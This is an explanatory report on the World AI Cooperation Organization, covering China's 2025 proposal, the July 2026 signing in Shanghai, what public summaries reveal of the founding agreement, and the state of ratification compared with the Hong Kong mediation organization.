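# The World AI Cooperation Organization: the July 2026 Shanghai agreement, its members and its reception

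## How the organization came to be founded

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, as did representatives of other countries and international organizations. The other signatories' delegates included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Twelve of the signatories were Asian states and 10 were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI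 co-operation body* (2026). By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members and had become the first to approve the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

An intergovernmental organization, such as the World Health Organization, is a body that states set up, normally by treaty, and whose members are states rather than companies or charities. Governments use a treaty because, unlike a summit, it can provide a permanent staff, a budget, a rule for taking decisions, and obligations that outlast the ministers who signed it. WAICO's founding agreement describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system, so it is not a UN agency, although Guterres attended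 the ceremony.

"AI governance" is a looser term that covers the rules, technical standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use AI. It can mean safety tests for the most capable models, liability when a system does harm, or deciding who gets computing power, data and trained engineers. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning help that lets a country build and use AI itself. Most other groups put safety first. When Chinese officials describe WAICO as a governance body, capacity building is a large part of what they mean.

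### The organization and the conference

WAICO is easy to confuse with WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an event held in Shanghai every July. Five Chinese ministries and commissions organized the ninth edition with the Shanghai government, and it ran from 17 to 20 July 2026. Much of it is a trade fair. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) puts attendance at more than 400,000. Samm Sacks of New America, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, found crowds around the humanoid robots in the exhibition hall, while the leaders gave their speeches in a separate building across the street.

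WAIC is a conference that states attend without becoming members. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organizations in 2026, more than three times the number of states that signed the agreement. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the conference, but Thailand is not on the list of signatories in Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026), published four days after the ceremony. Official accounts do not fully separate the conference from the signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents the signing as a major outcome of the conference, although the delegates signed the day before it opened.

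### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 proposal

Chinese officials trace WAICO to October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The Initiative is a statement of principles, which China (2025) later filed with a UN commission on science and technology. It gives development and security equal weight and calls on countries to build "open, fair and effective" governance arrangements through dialogue. China now had its first general position on AI governance to take to other governments. The Initiative also backed discussion, within the UN framework, of an international institution to govern AI. WAICO, which China founded less than three years later, is outside that framework, and none of the steps in between came with a public explanation of the change.

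For a while China worked through the UN. In his speech to the 2026 conference, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) listed what followed the Initiative: a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which passed by consensus, then a capacity-building action plan and a further cooperation initiative. Caixin Global traces some of WAICO's momentum to the work that China and Zambia, one of the 29 signatories, did together on capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. This history probably explains much of the later proposal's shape, since capacity building was the part of AI governance on which China had already found it could gather wide support.

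Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's WAIC, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The new element was an organization with a working name and a probable home. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) is the fullest early account, and relies on unnamed "sources involved in the matter". These sources said China wanted a platform for cooperation on innovation, and wanted to use it to help countries of the Global South (a loose name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) build their own capacity.

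Their larger aim was for the organization to bring countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together, and "gradually" to form a global framework and international standards for AI. It was also to fully respect the differences between national policies. These aims are in tension, because a common standard is useful only if somebody changes their practice to meet it. The 2025 account does not indicate who would have to change, or how the organization would settle disagreements between members.

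China issued a second document at the same conference, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* treats as a separate announcement. The plan has thirteen points, ranging from digital infrastructure and data supply to energy use, technical standards, safety and capacity building. Its novelty was to turn the principles of 2023 into a list of actions. It is not binding, and it did not depend on a new organization being set up. The accompanying ministerial-level meeting drew representatives of more than 40 countries and international organizations, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*. A year later, on 7 July 2026, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, told reporters that China had already advanced the plan's implementation, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of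 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The proposal for the organization was much less finished than the plan. Xinhua's account does not cover who could join, who would pay or how members would make decisions. China was still only "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, and was ready to discuss "relevant arrangements" with countries willing to join. In the government text quoted in Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, China also invited all "sincere and willing" countries to take part in the preparatory work. Pandaily, a technology trade site, adds that every participant would have an equal say, but this is its gloss on a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, usually translated as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The phrase does not specify a voting rule, and is compatible both with one vote per state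 and with the host drafting every decision and asking the others to agree.

### The year before the signing

Xi first backed the idea personally on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally raised the proposal at a multilateral summit of leaders. The proposal was largely the same, but Xi offered a new justification, that the organization would supply the world with "public goods" in AI through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards. He faced little competition from other great powers, since the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note.

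The center, part of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes of a "positive response from the international community", but going by Starr's list, only four of APEC's 21 member economies signed in July 2026: China, Russia, Indonesia and Malaysia.

The next public step was a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026, 29 days before the signing, at which the government presented a white paper on global governance. Wang Yi said there that China was speeding up its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said at the same event that China supported the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance. Apart from the faster pace, there was hardly any news. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, described the organization's purpose in almost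 exactly the words that Xinhua had used eleven months earlier, and Shanghai was still only the "tentatively planned" headquarters.

Very little is public about how governments agreed on the text of the treaty. Chinese officials have spoken of "preparations" without naming the states that took part in the drafting or saying how many drafts or rounds of talks there were. There is no public list of invitations either, so it is hard to tell why a government was missing from the ceremony. It may have turned China down, or China may never have seriously approached it. Some governments were perhaps just slow, since nine more founding members appeared between July and November.

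The agreement was signed 355 days after Li's speech, which is fast for a treaty among 29 states, several of them with small foreign ministries. For most of that time, China's public descriptions of the organization committed China to nothing. The most likely explanation for the speed is that China wrote most of the text and the other states commented on it, although a group of early partners could have done more of the drafting than anyone has disclosed. The speed would also fit an agreement that requires little of the states that sign it. Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell what, if anything, China gave up to win a signature.

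Several other diplomatic meetings that summer dealt with AI. The G7 leaders finished their summit in Évian, with the heads of several AI companies as guests, on the day of Wang's press conference. Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, met in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The UN's Geneva dialogue, open to all 193 member states, closed nine days before the signing. The signing took place on the eve of WAIC, where China had launched the idea a year before and where foreign delegations would be in town anyway, so its date was probably not a response to any of these meetings.

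### The signing and Xi's speech

The ceremony of 16 July settled some of what the 2025 proposal had left open. The organization now had an agreed text, a list of states willing to sign it, and a confirmed headquarters in Shanghai, previously only the tentative choice. The next morning, at the opening of WAIC, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed that his country host a Central Asian regional office, which suggests that the organization's structure beyond Shanghai was still open to negotiation.

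Xi spoke at the same opening on 17 July. Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that it was the first time he had attended the conference in person. Xi said that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai" and that "Our vision from one year ago is now a reality." He called it China's answer to the call of the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI.

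But the speech mentions WAICO by name only twice, and most of it is about other things. Xi organized it around four "observations". He asked for openness and open-source development. He asked for AI that stays under human control, and in the same passage objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that seems clearly aimed at Washington. He warned against letting AI erode the world's cultural diversity. Finally, he called for a consensus-based global framework, with an important role for the UN and help for poorer countries. Xi also referred to "loss of control", but did not give WAICO the job of preventing it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thought this reference, his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular, was the most interesting novelty in the speech.

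He also made new promises for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up AI application centers with six regional groupings (among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and bring its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, to 30 countries. In the speech, these were commitments by China to developing countries at large, although news reports tend to mention them together with WAICO. Xi did not make any of them conditional on membership, nor did he say that the organization would run or pay for any of them.

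"Has come into being" also overstated what existed that morning. Later the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the next stage was for China and the other founding members to get the organization working as soon as possible, 董 (2026) reported in *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*. On 9 November, when Lin's colleague Guo Jiakun welcomed China's own approval of the agreement, he still called it a contribution to setting up the organization.

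## What the founding agreement says

By early December 2026, the full text of the founding agreement had not appeared in any obvious place in Chinese, English or Russian. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November. Legislatures often publish a treaty when they vote on it, but the committee's decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) carried in full, is one sentence long and has no treaty attached. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, and Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site, quotes the resolution but not the agreement's text.

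The text may still have been published somewhere. The congress's gazette usually carries the treaties that the Standing Committee approves, Russia's official legal portal may have the agreement alongside the resolution, and Kazakhstan, Brazil or another signatory may have had to submit it to parliament. The UN should also publish it eventually, because Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, though they do so only after a treaty has entered into force.

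Until then, outsiders depend on summaries by governments and state media. The official summary is two sentences long in Xinhua's Chinese report of the ceremony and three in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Three days after the signing, Xinhua published a longer account based on unnamed "relevant parties". There are also Russian descriptions, which are worded differently.

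These accounts are unreliable on small points. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, of the Russian president's office, as Russia's signatory. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the newspaper of Russia's parliament, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, and quotes a government order for his ministry to sign. Since the summaries differ on who signed, it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single adjective in any of them.

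### Organs, votes and money

According to Xinhua's longer account, the agreement covers the organization's purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, among other things. The account does not describe the structure or the decision-making procedures.

| Subject | What the public accounts give | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organization with its headquarters in Shanghai | Its powers to own property, hire staff and make contracts |
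| Membership | The agreement has provisions on it; early signatories are "founding members" | Who may join later, who admits them, whether founders have extra rights |
| Organs | The agreement sets out a structure | Their names and composition, and how the organization chooses its head |
| Decisions | The agreement sets out a procedure | Consensus, majority or weighted votes, and whether decisions bind members |
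| Budget | Nothing | Who pays, how much, and what happens to a state that does not |
| Privileges and immunities | Nothing | What protection staff and delegates have from Chinese law |
| Disputes and withdrawal | Nothing | Who settles disagreements, and how a member leaves |

Xinhua's list is open-ended, so the agreement may well cover budget, immunities and withdrawal too. Most treaties of this kind do.

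The voting rule matters most, because it would settle much of the argument about whether China controls the organization. With one vote per state and a simple majority, 20 of the 38 founding members could outvote China. Under consensus, any member, including China, could block a decision, and the people who write the drafts, in most organizations the permanent staff, would have the real influence. Votes could also be weighted, as they are at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded and hosts. Votes there largely follow each member's capital, and China has a little over a quarter of them, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority.

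The way Russia accepted the agreement is the one decent clue to how much power WAICO's organs have. Under Russia's law on international treaties, parliament must ratify any treaty that transfers some of the state's powers to an international organization or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. Parliament did not ratify the WAICO agreement. Vesti reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin instead signed a government resolution accepting it and told the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Presumably Russia's government lawyers had read the whole text and concluded that WAICO's organs cannot make decisions that bind Russia. China's use of its legislature is less informative, because the Standing Committee approves any agreement that counts as important, whatever powers it creates.

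The Chinese decision of 6 November is weaker evidence. China often attaches a reservation when a treaty would let another party take it to the International Court of Justice, and the decision contains no reservations. The agreement therefore probably has no such clause, which would be unsurprising because China proposed the treaty and was free to draft it as it wished.

### The stated principles

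According to the official summary, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and adheres to a people-centred principle. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". As summarized, these statements describe WAICO's conduct and purpose, and none is a promise by a member about its own companies, laws or citizens. A state that joins would owe the general duties that come with any treaty, such as carrying it out in good faith, plus whatever specific duties the unseen articles contain.

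Article 1 of the UN Charter lists four purposes: keeping international peace and security; developing friendly relations based on equal rights and self-determination; cooperating on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, including respect for human rights; and serving as a center where states harmonize their actions. UN members accepted these purposes when they joined, so repeating them in the Shanghai agreement adds no new duty. Chinese multilateral texts also commonly open by citing them.

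The accounts differ over how much of the Charter the agreement invokes. The ministry's summary mentions only its purposes, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* mentions only its principles, and Xinhua's later account describes the organization as defending both. The difference matters legally because the principles are in Article 2, which contains the sovereign equality of states, the ban on the use of force, and the rule against UN intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A government worried about outsiders inspecting its AI industry would want Article 2 in the text.

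**"Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits"** translates a six-character Chinese phrase, 共商共建共享, which literally means something like "discuss together, build together, share together". China made it a slogan of the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure program, in the mid-2010s and later applied it to global governance in general. Only "joint contribution" could place a burden on members, since it implies that each state provides money, data, staff or computing power. None of the accounts includes a figure for these contributions or a requirement to make them.

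The Chinese wording is also softer here than elsewhere in the sentence. The summary calls consultation, contribution and sharing a 理念, an idea or outlook (the ministry translates it as "vision"), and uses 原则, "principle", only for being people-centred. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used 理念 again on 9 November, when he said that China would keep to this outlook as it turned WAICO into a working body, as 曹 and 孙 reported. Because an outlook is hard to breach, a member that felt China had not consulted it could complain but would need to point to a procedural rule. Any such rule will be in the articles on decision-making.

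The agreement's term "people-centred" is 以人为本 in Chinese, which means taking human beings as the basis. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also uses the term and explains it more fully, stating that AI should increase the common well-being of humanity, on condition that it protects social security and respects people's rights and interests. "Social security" here means public order and safety, not pensions. The condition therefore protects both individuals and the state's idea of order, without indicating which prevails when they conflict.

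English readers can easily misread "people-centered" because it is also the usual translation of 以人民为中心, a slogan of Xi's domestic politics in which "the people" are a political body led by the party. According to the Chinese summary, the agreement uses a more neutral term, which Chinese writers also use for what the OECD and other Western-led bodies call "human-centred" AI. This may have made the wording easier for governments with quite different politics to accept, since each already uses the term at home.

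The English versions of the agreement's aim differ slightly. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives it as "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair". In the ministry's version, the aim is to ensure AI's healthy and orderly development in that direction, and the Chinese text supports this wording. A great deal of AI that is not yet safe or fair is compatible with the ministry's wording but could fail to meet Xinhua's.

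The individual words are also broad. 安全 covers both "safety" (a system does not cause accidents) and "security" (a system does not threaten the state, and nobody can break into it). Chinese officials can use it when discussing a model that helps a terrorist or a chatbot that produces banned political opinions. "Fair" in this setting seems to be mostly about countries, though it can also mean that an algorithm does not discriminate between people. Xinhua's account describes the organization as making sure that developing countries "benefit equally" from AI, and does not mention biased algorithms.

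The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out of that year's WAIC, also lists safety and fairness together, in the phrase "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The 2025 Action Plan likewise called for AI that is "safe and controllable". The summaries of the 2026 agreement do not mention controllability, the quality that matters most to people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. The negotiators did not necessarily remove it, since a two-sentence summary has to leave something out, and Xi called for human control of AI in his speech the next morning. But the speech is not binding, and whether the treaty includes the word is one of the first things to check when the text is published.

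### What happened to sovereignty

The 2025 Action Plan is a good baseline. In translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by calling AI "a new field of human development". China's 2023 Initiative opens with the same sentence, so the drafters reused their own language. The plan then sets out six goals and principles: AI for good and for the people, respect for sovereignty, an orientation towards development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and openness and cooperation.

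Most items on the 2025 list appear in some form in the summary of the agreement. "For good" became "beneficial", "for the people" is close to "people-centred", and development, safety, fairness and cooperation are all included. Respect for sovereignty, which was second on the list, does not appear in the summary.

Respect for sovereignty reappears in a slightly different form in Xinhua's account of 19 July, which says members will keep to "sovereign equality, mutual respect" and joint consultation. This is Xinhua's paraphrase, so the treaty may not contain those words. Sovereign equality is also a narrower idea. It means that Laos and China have the same legal standing in the organization, which matters for votes and seats. The 2023 Initiative applied respect for sovereignty to conduct. It said that a country supplying AI products abroad should obey the laws of the country receiving them,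 and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. A treaty with these provisions would put a duty on exporters of AI, including large ones such as China.

The agreement most likely retains the principle of sovereignty in some form. A Chinese-sponsored treaty with Russia among its signatories would be odd without it, and a reference to the Charter's principles would be enough to include it. It is much less certain that the agreement retains the exporter's duty, which no account of the agreement mentions.

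Another sentence in the same account may protect members' freedom of action better in practice than any principle. It says that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on its AI development. The first part reassures governments that also want to work with Washington. In the second, the word "unnecessary" implies that some constraints might be necessary, without indicating who would decide. But the sentence was meant to persuade undecided governments to join, and they probably took it as a promise of no constraints at all.

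The summaries also omit the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind", which appears in the opening of China's 2023 Initiative. The slogan is closely associated with Xi, and some governments have resisted its use in UN documents. The summary of the agreement ends instead with the uncontroversial goal of AI for the benefit of all humanity. If the treaty also leaves out the slogan, that would be a small sign that China wrote the text with reluctant signatories in mind. However, such slogans usually appear in long preambles, and the treaty's preamble is as hard to find as the rest of it.

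### The functions

The most specific list of functions comes from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), through which former Soviet states coordinate on telecommunications and post. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards, ensuring that different AI systems can work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

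A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring how often a medical AI system makes mistakes or recording what data went into it. Harmonizing standards would mean that members do these things the same way, so a regulator in Uzbekistan could rely on a test done in Indonesia and a company would not have to repeat it. Interoperability means that systems from different makers can exchange data and work together. Open-source support could cover shared code libraries as well as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. These measures would make AI cheaper for members to adopt. They would also favor the country whose methods and models became the common ones, which among WAICO's members would usually be China.

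Xinhua's account of 19 July describes the organization's future work differently. The priority is capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second task is to match countries that have AI technology with countries that need it and to promote, with adjustments for national conditions, "AI Plus", the name of China's domestic program for putting AI into every branch of the economy. The third is to support the UN, including its Global Digital Compact of 2024 and its development goals.

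Both lists include open source, but only the RCC's includes standards and interoperability. Their absence from the other list is surprising because aligning standards was a central aim when China proposed the organization in 2025. Perhaps the agreement includes standards among its functions, and the Chinese officials who briefed Xinhua preferred to talk about training and trade, which appeal more to poor countries than common rules do. The RCC may instead have been working from older material, since on 17 July it still described Shanghai as the "planned" headquarters, a day after the signing had settled the location.

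The RCC lists the organization's aims as wider cooperation in line with the UN Charter, better access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* gave the same aims on the same day in almost the same words, so both probably copied one Russian source. Neither Chinese account uses the words "ethical" or "trustworthy." If the Russian source was quoting the agreement, the agreement's article on purposes is longer than the official summary suggests.

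Every function reported so far is something the organization would do for its members or help them do together. Neither list includes testing models, inspecting laboratories, collecting accident reports or issuing licenses.

### A hard case

Suppose a company in a member state finds, in its own tests, that its new model can break into the control systems of foreign power grids, and carries on anyway. Would the founding agreement oblige the government to do anything?

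Judging by what is public, the agreement would not require the host government to act. Ensuring that AI develops in a safe direction is the organization's aim, and the government could fairly answer that it supports the aim and has broken no rule. A WAICO standard for testing dangerous capabilities might help in time, but none exists, and standards are normally voluntary unless a government writes them into its own law. If Russia's way of accepting the agreement is a fair guide, the organization's bodies could not order the government to act either. Another member could raise the matter at a meeting, but the host government could reply that it saw no need for further constraints, which is close to what China said when recruiting it.

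The answer would change only if the text contained a duty to notify other members of dangerous results, test models before release, admit inspectors, or stop a training run. Nobody has reported such a clause. One of the unseen articles could contain one, but that is unlikely, because it would have been the most newsworthy thing in the treaty and would be hard to reconcile with the assurance about constraints.

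The government would still have some obligations from outside the agreement. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. That rule applies to all states, whether or not they are members of WAICO. It is unsettled how the rule applies to a model that has so far attacked nobody.

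The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) requires each party to adopt measures for identifying, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, including risks that private companies create. WAICO's public summaries contain no similar obligations on governments. But the convention largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that had joined the convention would have to act once the company released the model, and perhaps during risky tests. While the model was still in training, the convention would require little more of the government than the Shanghai agreement appears to.

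## When the organization begins to exist in law

In early December 2026, the founding agreement was not yet in force, as far as anyone had announced. This was another, simpler reason it would not oblige a government to stop a dangerous model. Signing a treaty of this kind does not usually make it binding, and the organization it describes does not exist in law until the treaty binds somebody.

News reports often treat four separate events as one: signing, ratification, entry into force and the opening of a working secretariat. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported the signing of a treaty to establish the body, but its headline treats the body as already founded. A day later the RCC wrote that the organization "currently has 29 member states". Xinhua was more careful, writing that the organization "will be" an independent body, but it also wrote that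 signing had made the 29 countries founding members. "Founding member" is a political label at this point, because the organization does not yet exist in law.

| Stage | What it changes in law | WAICO in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The state must not defeat the treaty's purpose | 38 founding members by China's count |
| Ratification | The state consents to be bound | China and Russia have decided at home to join |
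| Entry into force | The treaty binds the states that consented, and the organization exists | Not announced; the number of ratifications needed is not public |
| Working secretariat | Nothing by itself, but somebody can now do the work | No head, address, staff or budget announced |

### What a signature commits a state to

The rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. China and Russia are parties to it. Indonesia and South Africa, which have signed the WAICO agreement, are not, but courts generally treat the convention's main rules as customary law that applies to every state.

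Under Article 12, states can agree that signature alone will bind them, which is common for minor agreements between two governments. Otherwise a signature confirms the text and shows the government's interest in joining, and the state consents to be bound later. China and Russia both took a later step, so the WAICO agreement must at least allow for one. It might also let a state bind itself by signature alone, as some Council of Europe treaties do, but no government is known to have claimed to be bound this way.

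This is why governments can sign quickly. CCTV News (2026) reported that eight more states signed in Beijing on 30 and 31 July, several of them through their ambassadors.

A signatory's one duty in the meantime, under Article 18, is to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The textbook case is a state that signs a treaty to return a work of art and then destroys the work before the treaty takes effect. The duty is narrow and does not require the state to start carrying out the treaty.

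A signatory would find it hard to defeat the purpose of an agreement that sets up an organization. China perhaps could, by refusing to let the other members' delegates into Shanghai, but a smaller signatory would struggle to. It could join a US-led technology group, buy all its chips from American companies, or let a local company train a dangerous model, and WAICO could still open and operate. The signatory would also owe no membership dues until the treaty bound it.

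A signatory can also decide not to become a party. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but wrote to the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. A government that signed in Shanghai could send a similar letter.

### China's approval and Russia's acceptance

People use the word "ratification" for both a domestic step and an international one. Domestically, a parliament or cabinet decides that the state should be bound. The state then takes the international step by delivering a formal document, called an instrument, and under Article 16 its consent normally dates from that delivery. This international step may also be called "acceptance" or "approval", with the same effect.

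China completed the domestic part of ratification on 6 November, 113 days after the signing. The one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily carried contains no declarations or reservations (statements by which a state excludes or changes a provision for itself). It doesn't exclude Hong Kong or Macau, as Chinese decisions on treaties sometimes do. It also doesn't give a date for entry into force or the number of other states that must ratify first.

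The decision carries slightly more weight than the English word "approve" suggests. The Chinese verb is 批准, which China's treaty law uses for ratification by the Standing Committee. The law uses a different word, 核准, for the lighter procedure in which the cabinet approves a treaty.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was the first to approve the agreement. This is probably true, since no other government is known to have claimed an earlier date. But 曹 and 孙 do not report Guo saying that China had delivered its instrument. A commentary in *Guangming Daily* (2026), a Communist Party newspaper, said more precisely that China was the first to finish its "domestic legal procedures", and that this created the conditions for the organization to operate and set an example for the other founding members.

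Russia's steps are easier to trace than China's because the Russian government published two documents. An order published on 17 July approved the digital ministry's proposal to sign the agreement, which the foreign and justice ministries had already cleared, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*. The resolution accepting the agreement appeared on Russia's official legal portal on 18 November, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Sostav (2026), a Russian trade site, links to the resolution under the official publication number 0001202611180027.

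Russia's consent probably counts towards the agreement's entry into force only once its foreign ministry has notified the Chinese government, and it is not publicly known whether the ministry has done so.

No third state had publicly reported finishing by early December, although a decree in a small country's official gazette could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Some signatories will probably be slow. Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties, which often takes years, and Kenyan law also gives parliament a say. Loose wording in the press makes progress harder to follow. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Omirgazy, 2026), for example, called Kazakhstan's signature "accession", a word that treaty lawyers normally keep for a state that joins without having signed.

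### How many ratifications it takes

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty takes effect on the terms it sets. Founding treaties nearly always require a set number of ratifications, often followed by a waiting period of about a month. WAICO's number is not public. If a treaty has no such rule, and the negotiating states have not agreed on one separately, it takes effect only once all of them have consented. One slow parliament could then delay the treaty for everyone, so a government in a hurry is unlikely to have kept that default.

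Events since November narrow the number down only a little. It is presumably more than one, because Chinese officials still talked of preparations after China's approval, although a waiting period or an undelivered instrument would also explain that. It could be two, if Russia's notification was still on its way in early December, or any higher number.

The depositary is the state or organization that collects and counts the instruments. Russia's instruction to notify Beijing suggests that China has this role, as host governments often do. The job is mostly clerical, and Article 76 requires the depositary to act impartially. The first reliable news of entry into force will therefore probably come from China's foreign ministry.

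Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. No public account of the Shanghai agreement mentions a clause allowing this.

### The secretariat

A secretariat is an organization's permanent staff, and it can start work before the founding treaty is in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. But its signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has a few hundred staff and runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

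China has not announced a preparatory commission for WAICO. As of early December, it had not publicly named a head or a candidate for the post. The headquarters city had been chosen, but no address, staff size or budget had been published. China will probably pay most of the early costs, as the host and the member with the most at stake, but no official seems to have said so.

Officials have spoken in general terms. In August, *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (Dergay, 2026) reported Beijing's view that the organization was still in its early stages. In early November, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it was actively working to get the organization running, according to *Guangming Daily*. The agency also oversees "AI Plus", the domestic program that WAICO is expected to promote abroad, so the foreign ministry is evidently not setting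 up the organization alone.

Kazakhstan has offered to host the inaugural meeting in Astana, Omirgazy reported in July, but no date or place was public by early December. That meeting is the next step to watch for after the agreement enters into force, because members usually choose an organization's head and adopt its budget when they first meet. WAICO will also need a headquarters agreement with China to settle matters such as taxes, visas and immunities, unless the founding agreement already covers them.

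Much of this could be happening in private. Governments do not usually announce that they are looking at office space, and China may already be discussing a candidate to lead the organization with other governments.

### The mediation organization in Hong Kong

The closest precedent is the International Organization for Mediation, which China also launched and hosts in Hong Kong. It helps states and companies settle disputes through a neutral mediator. Its convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force.

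| Step | Mediation organization | Days after signing | WAICO | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 30 May 2025, 33 states | 0 | 16 July 2026, 29 states | 0 |
| Approval by China's legislature | 27 June 2025 | 28 | 6 November 2026 | 113 |
| Entry into force | 29 August 2025 | 91 | Not announced by 5 December 2026 | More than 142, if not yet in force |
| Opening | 20 October 2025 | 143 | Not announced by 5 December 2026 | More than 142 |

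If WAICO had kept to the mediation convention's timetable, its agreement would have come into force on 15 October and the organization would have opened on 6 December. It was clearly behind, and most of the delay came before China's approval, which took four times as long. The mediation convention entered into force 63 days after China's legislature approved it, and the mediation organization opened 52 days later. Counted from China's approval of WAICO's agreement, the same intervals would bring the agreement into force around 8 January 2027 and open WAICO around 1 March.

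There are good reasons not to put much weight on either date. The January date assumes that WAICO's threshold is about as low as three. The mediation organization also had longer to prepare. A preparatory office had been working in Hong Kong since February 2023, more than two years before the signing, and the city had already chosen a former police station for the headquarters. WAICO went from a public proposal to a signed treaty in under a year, so more of its practical work may have remained in July.

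The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took longer than the mediation organization. Fifty states signed its articles on 29 June 2015, and it opened 201 days later, after meeting a stricter requirement of ten ratifications by states holding at least half of the initial capital. At that pace WAICO would open in early February 2027. These are only two precedents, but they show that China can get a new organization running within about seven months of a signing when it has prepared in advance. Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Serbia signed both the mediation convention and the WAICO agreement, so they are plausible early members, although signing both is weak evidence of how fast they will ratify.

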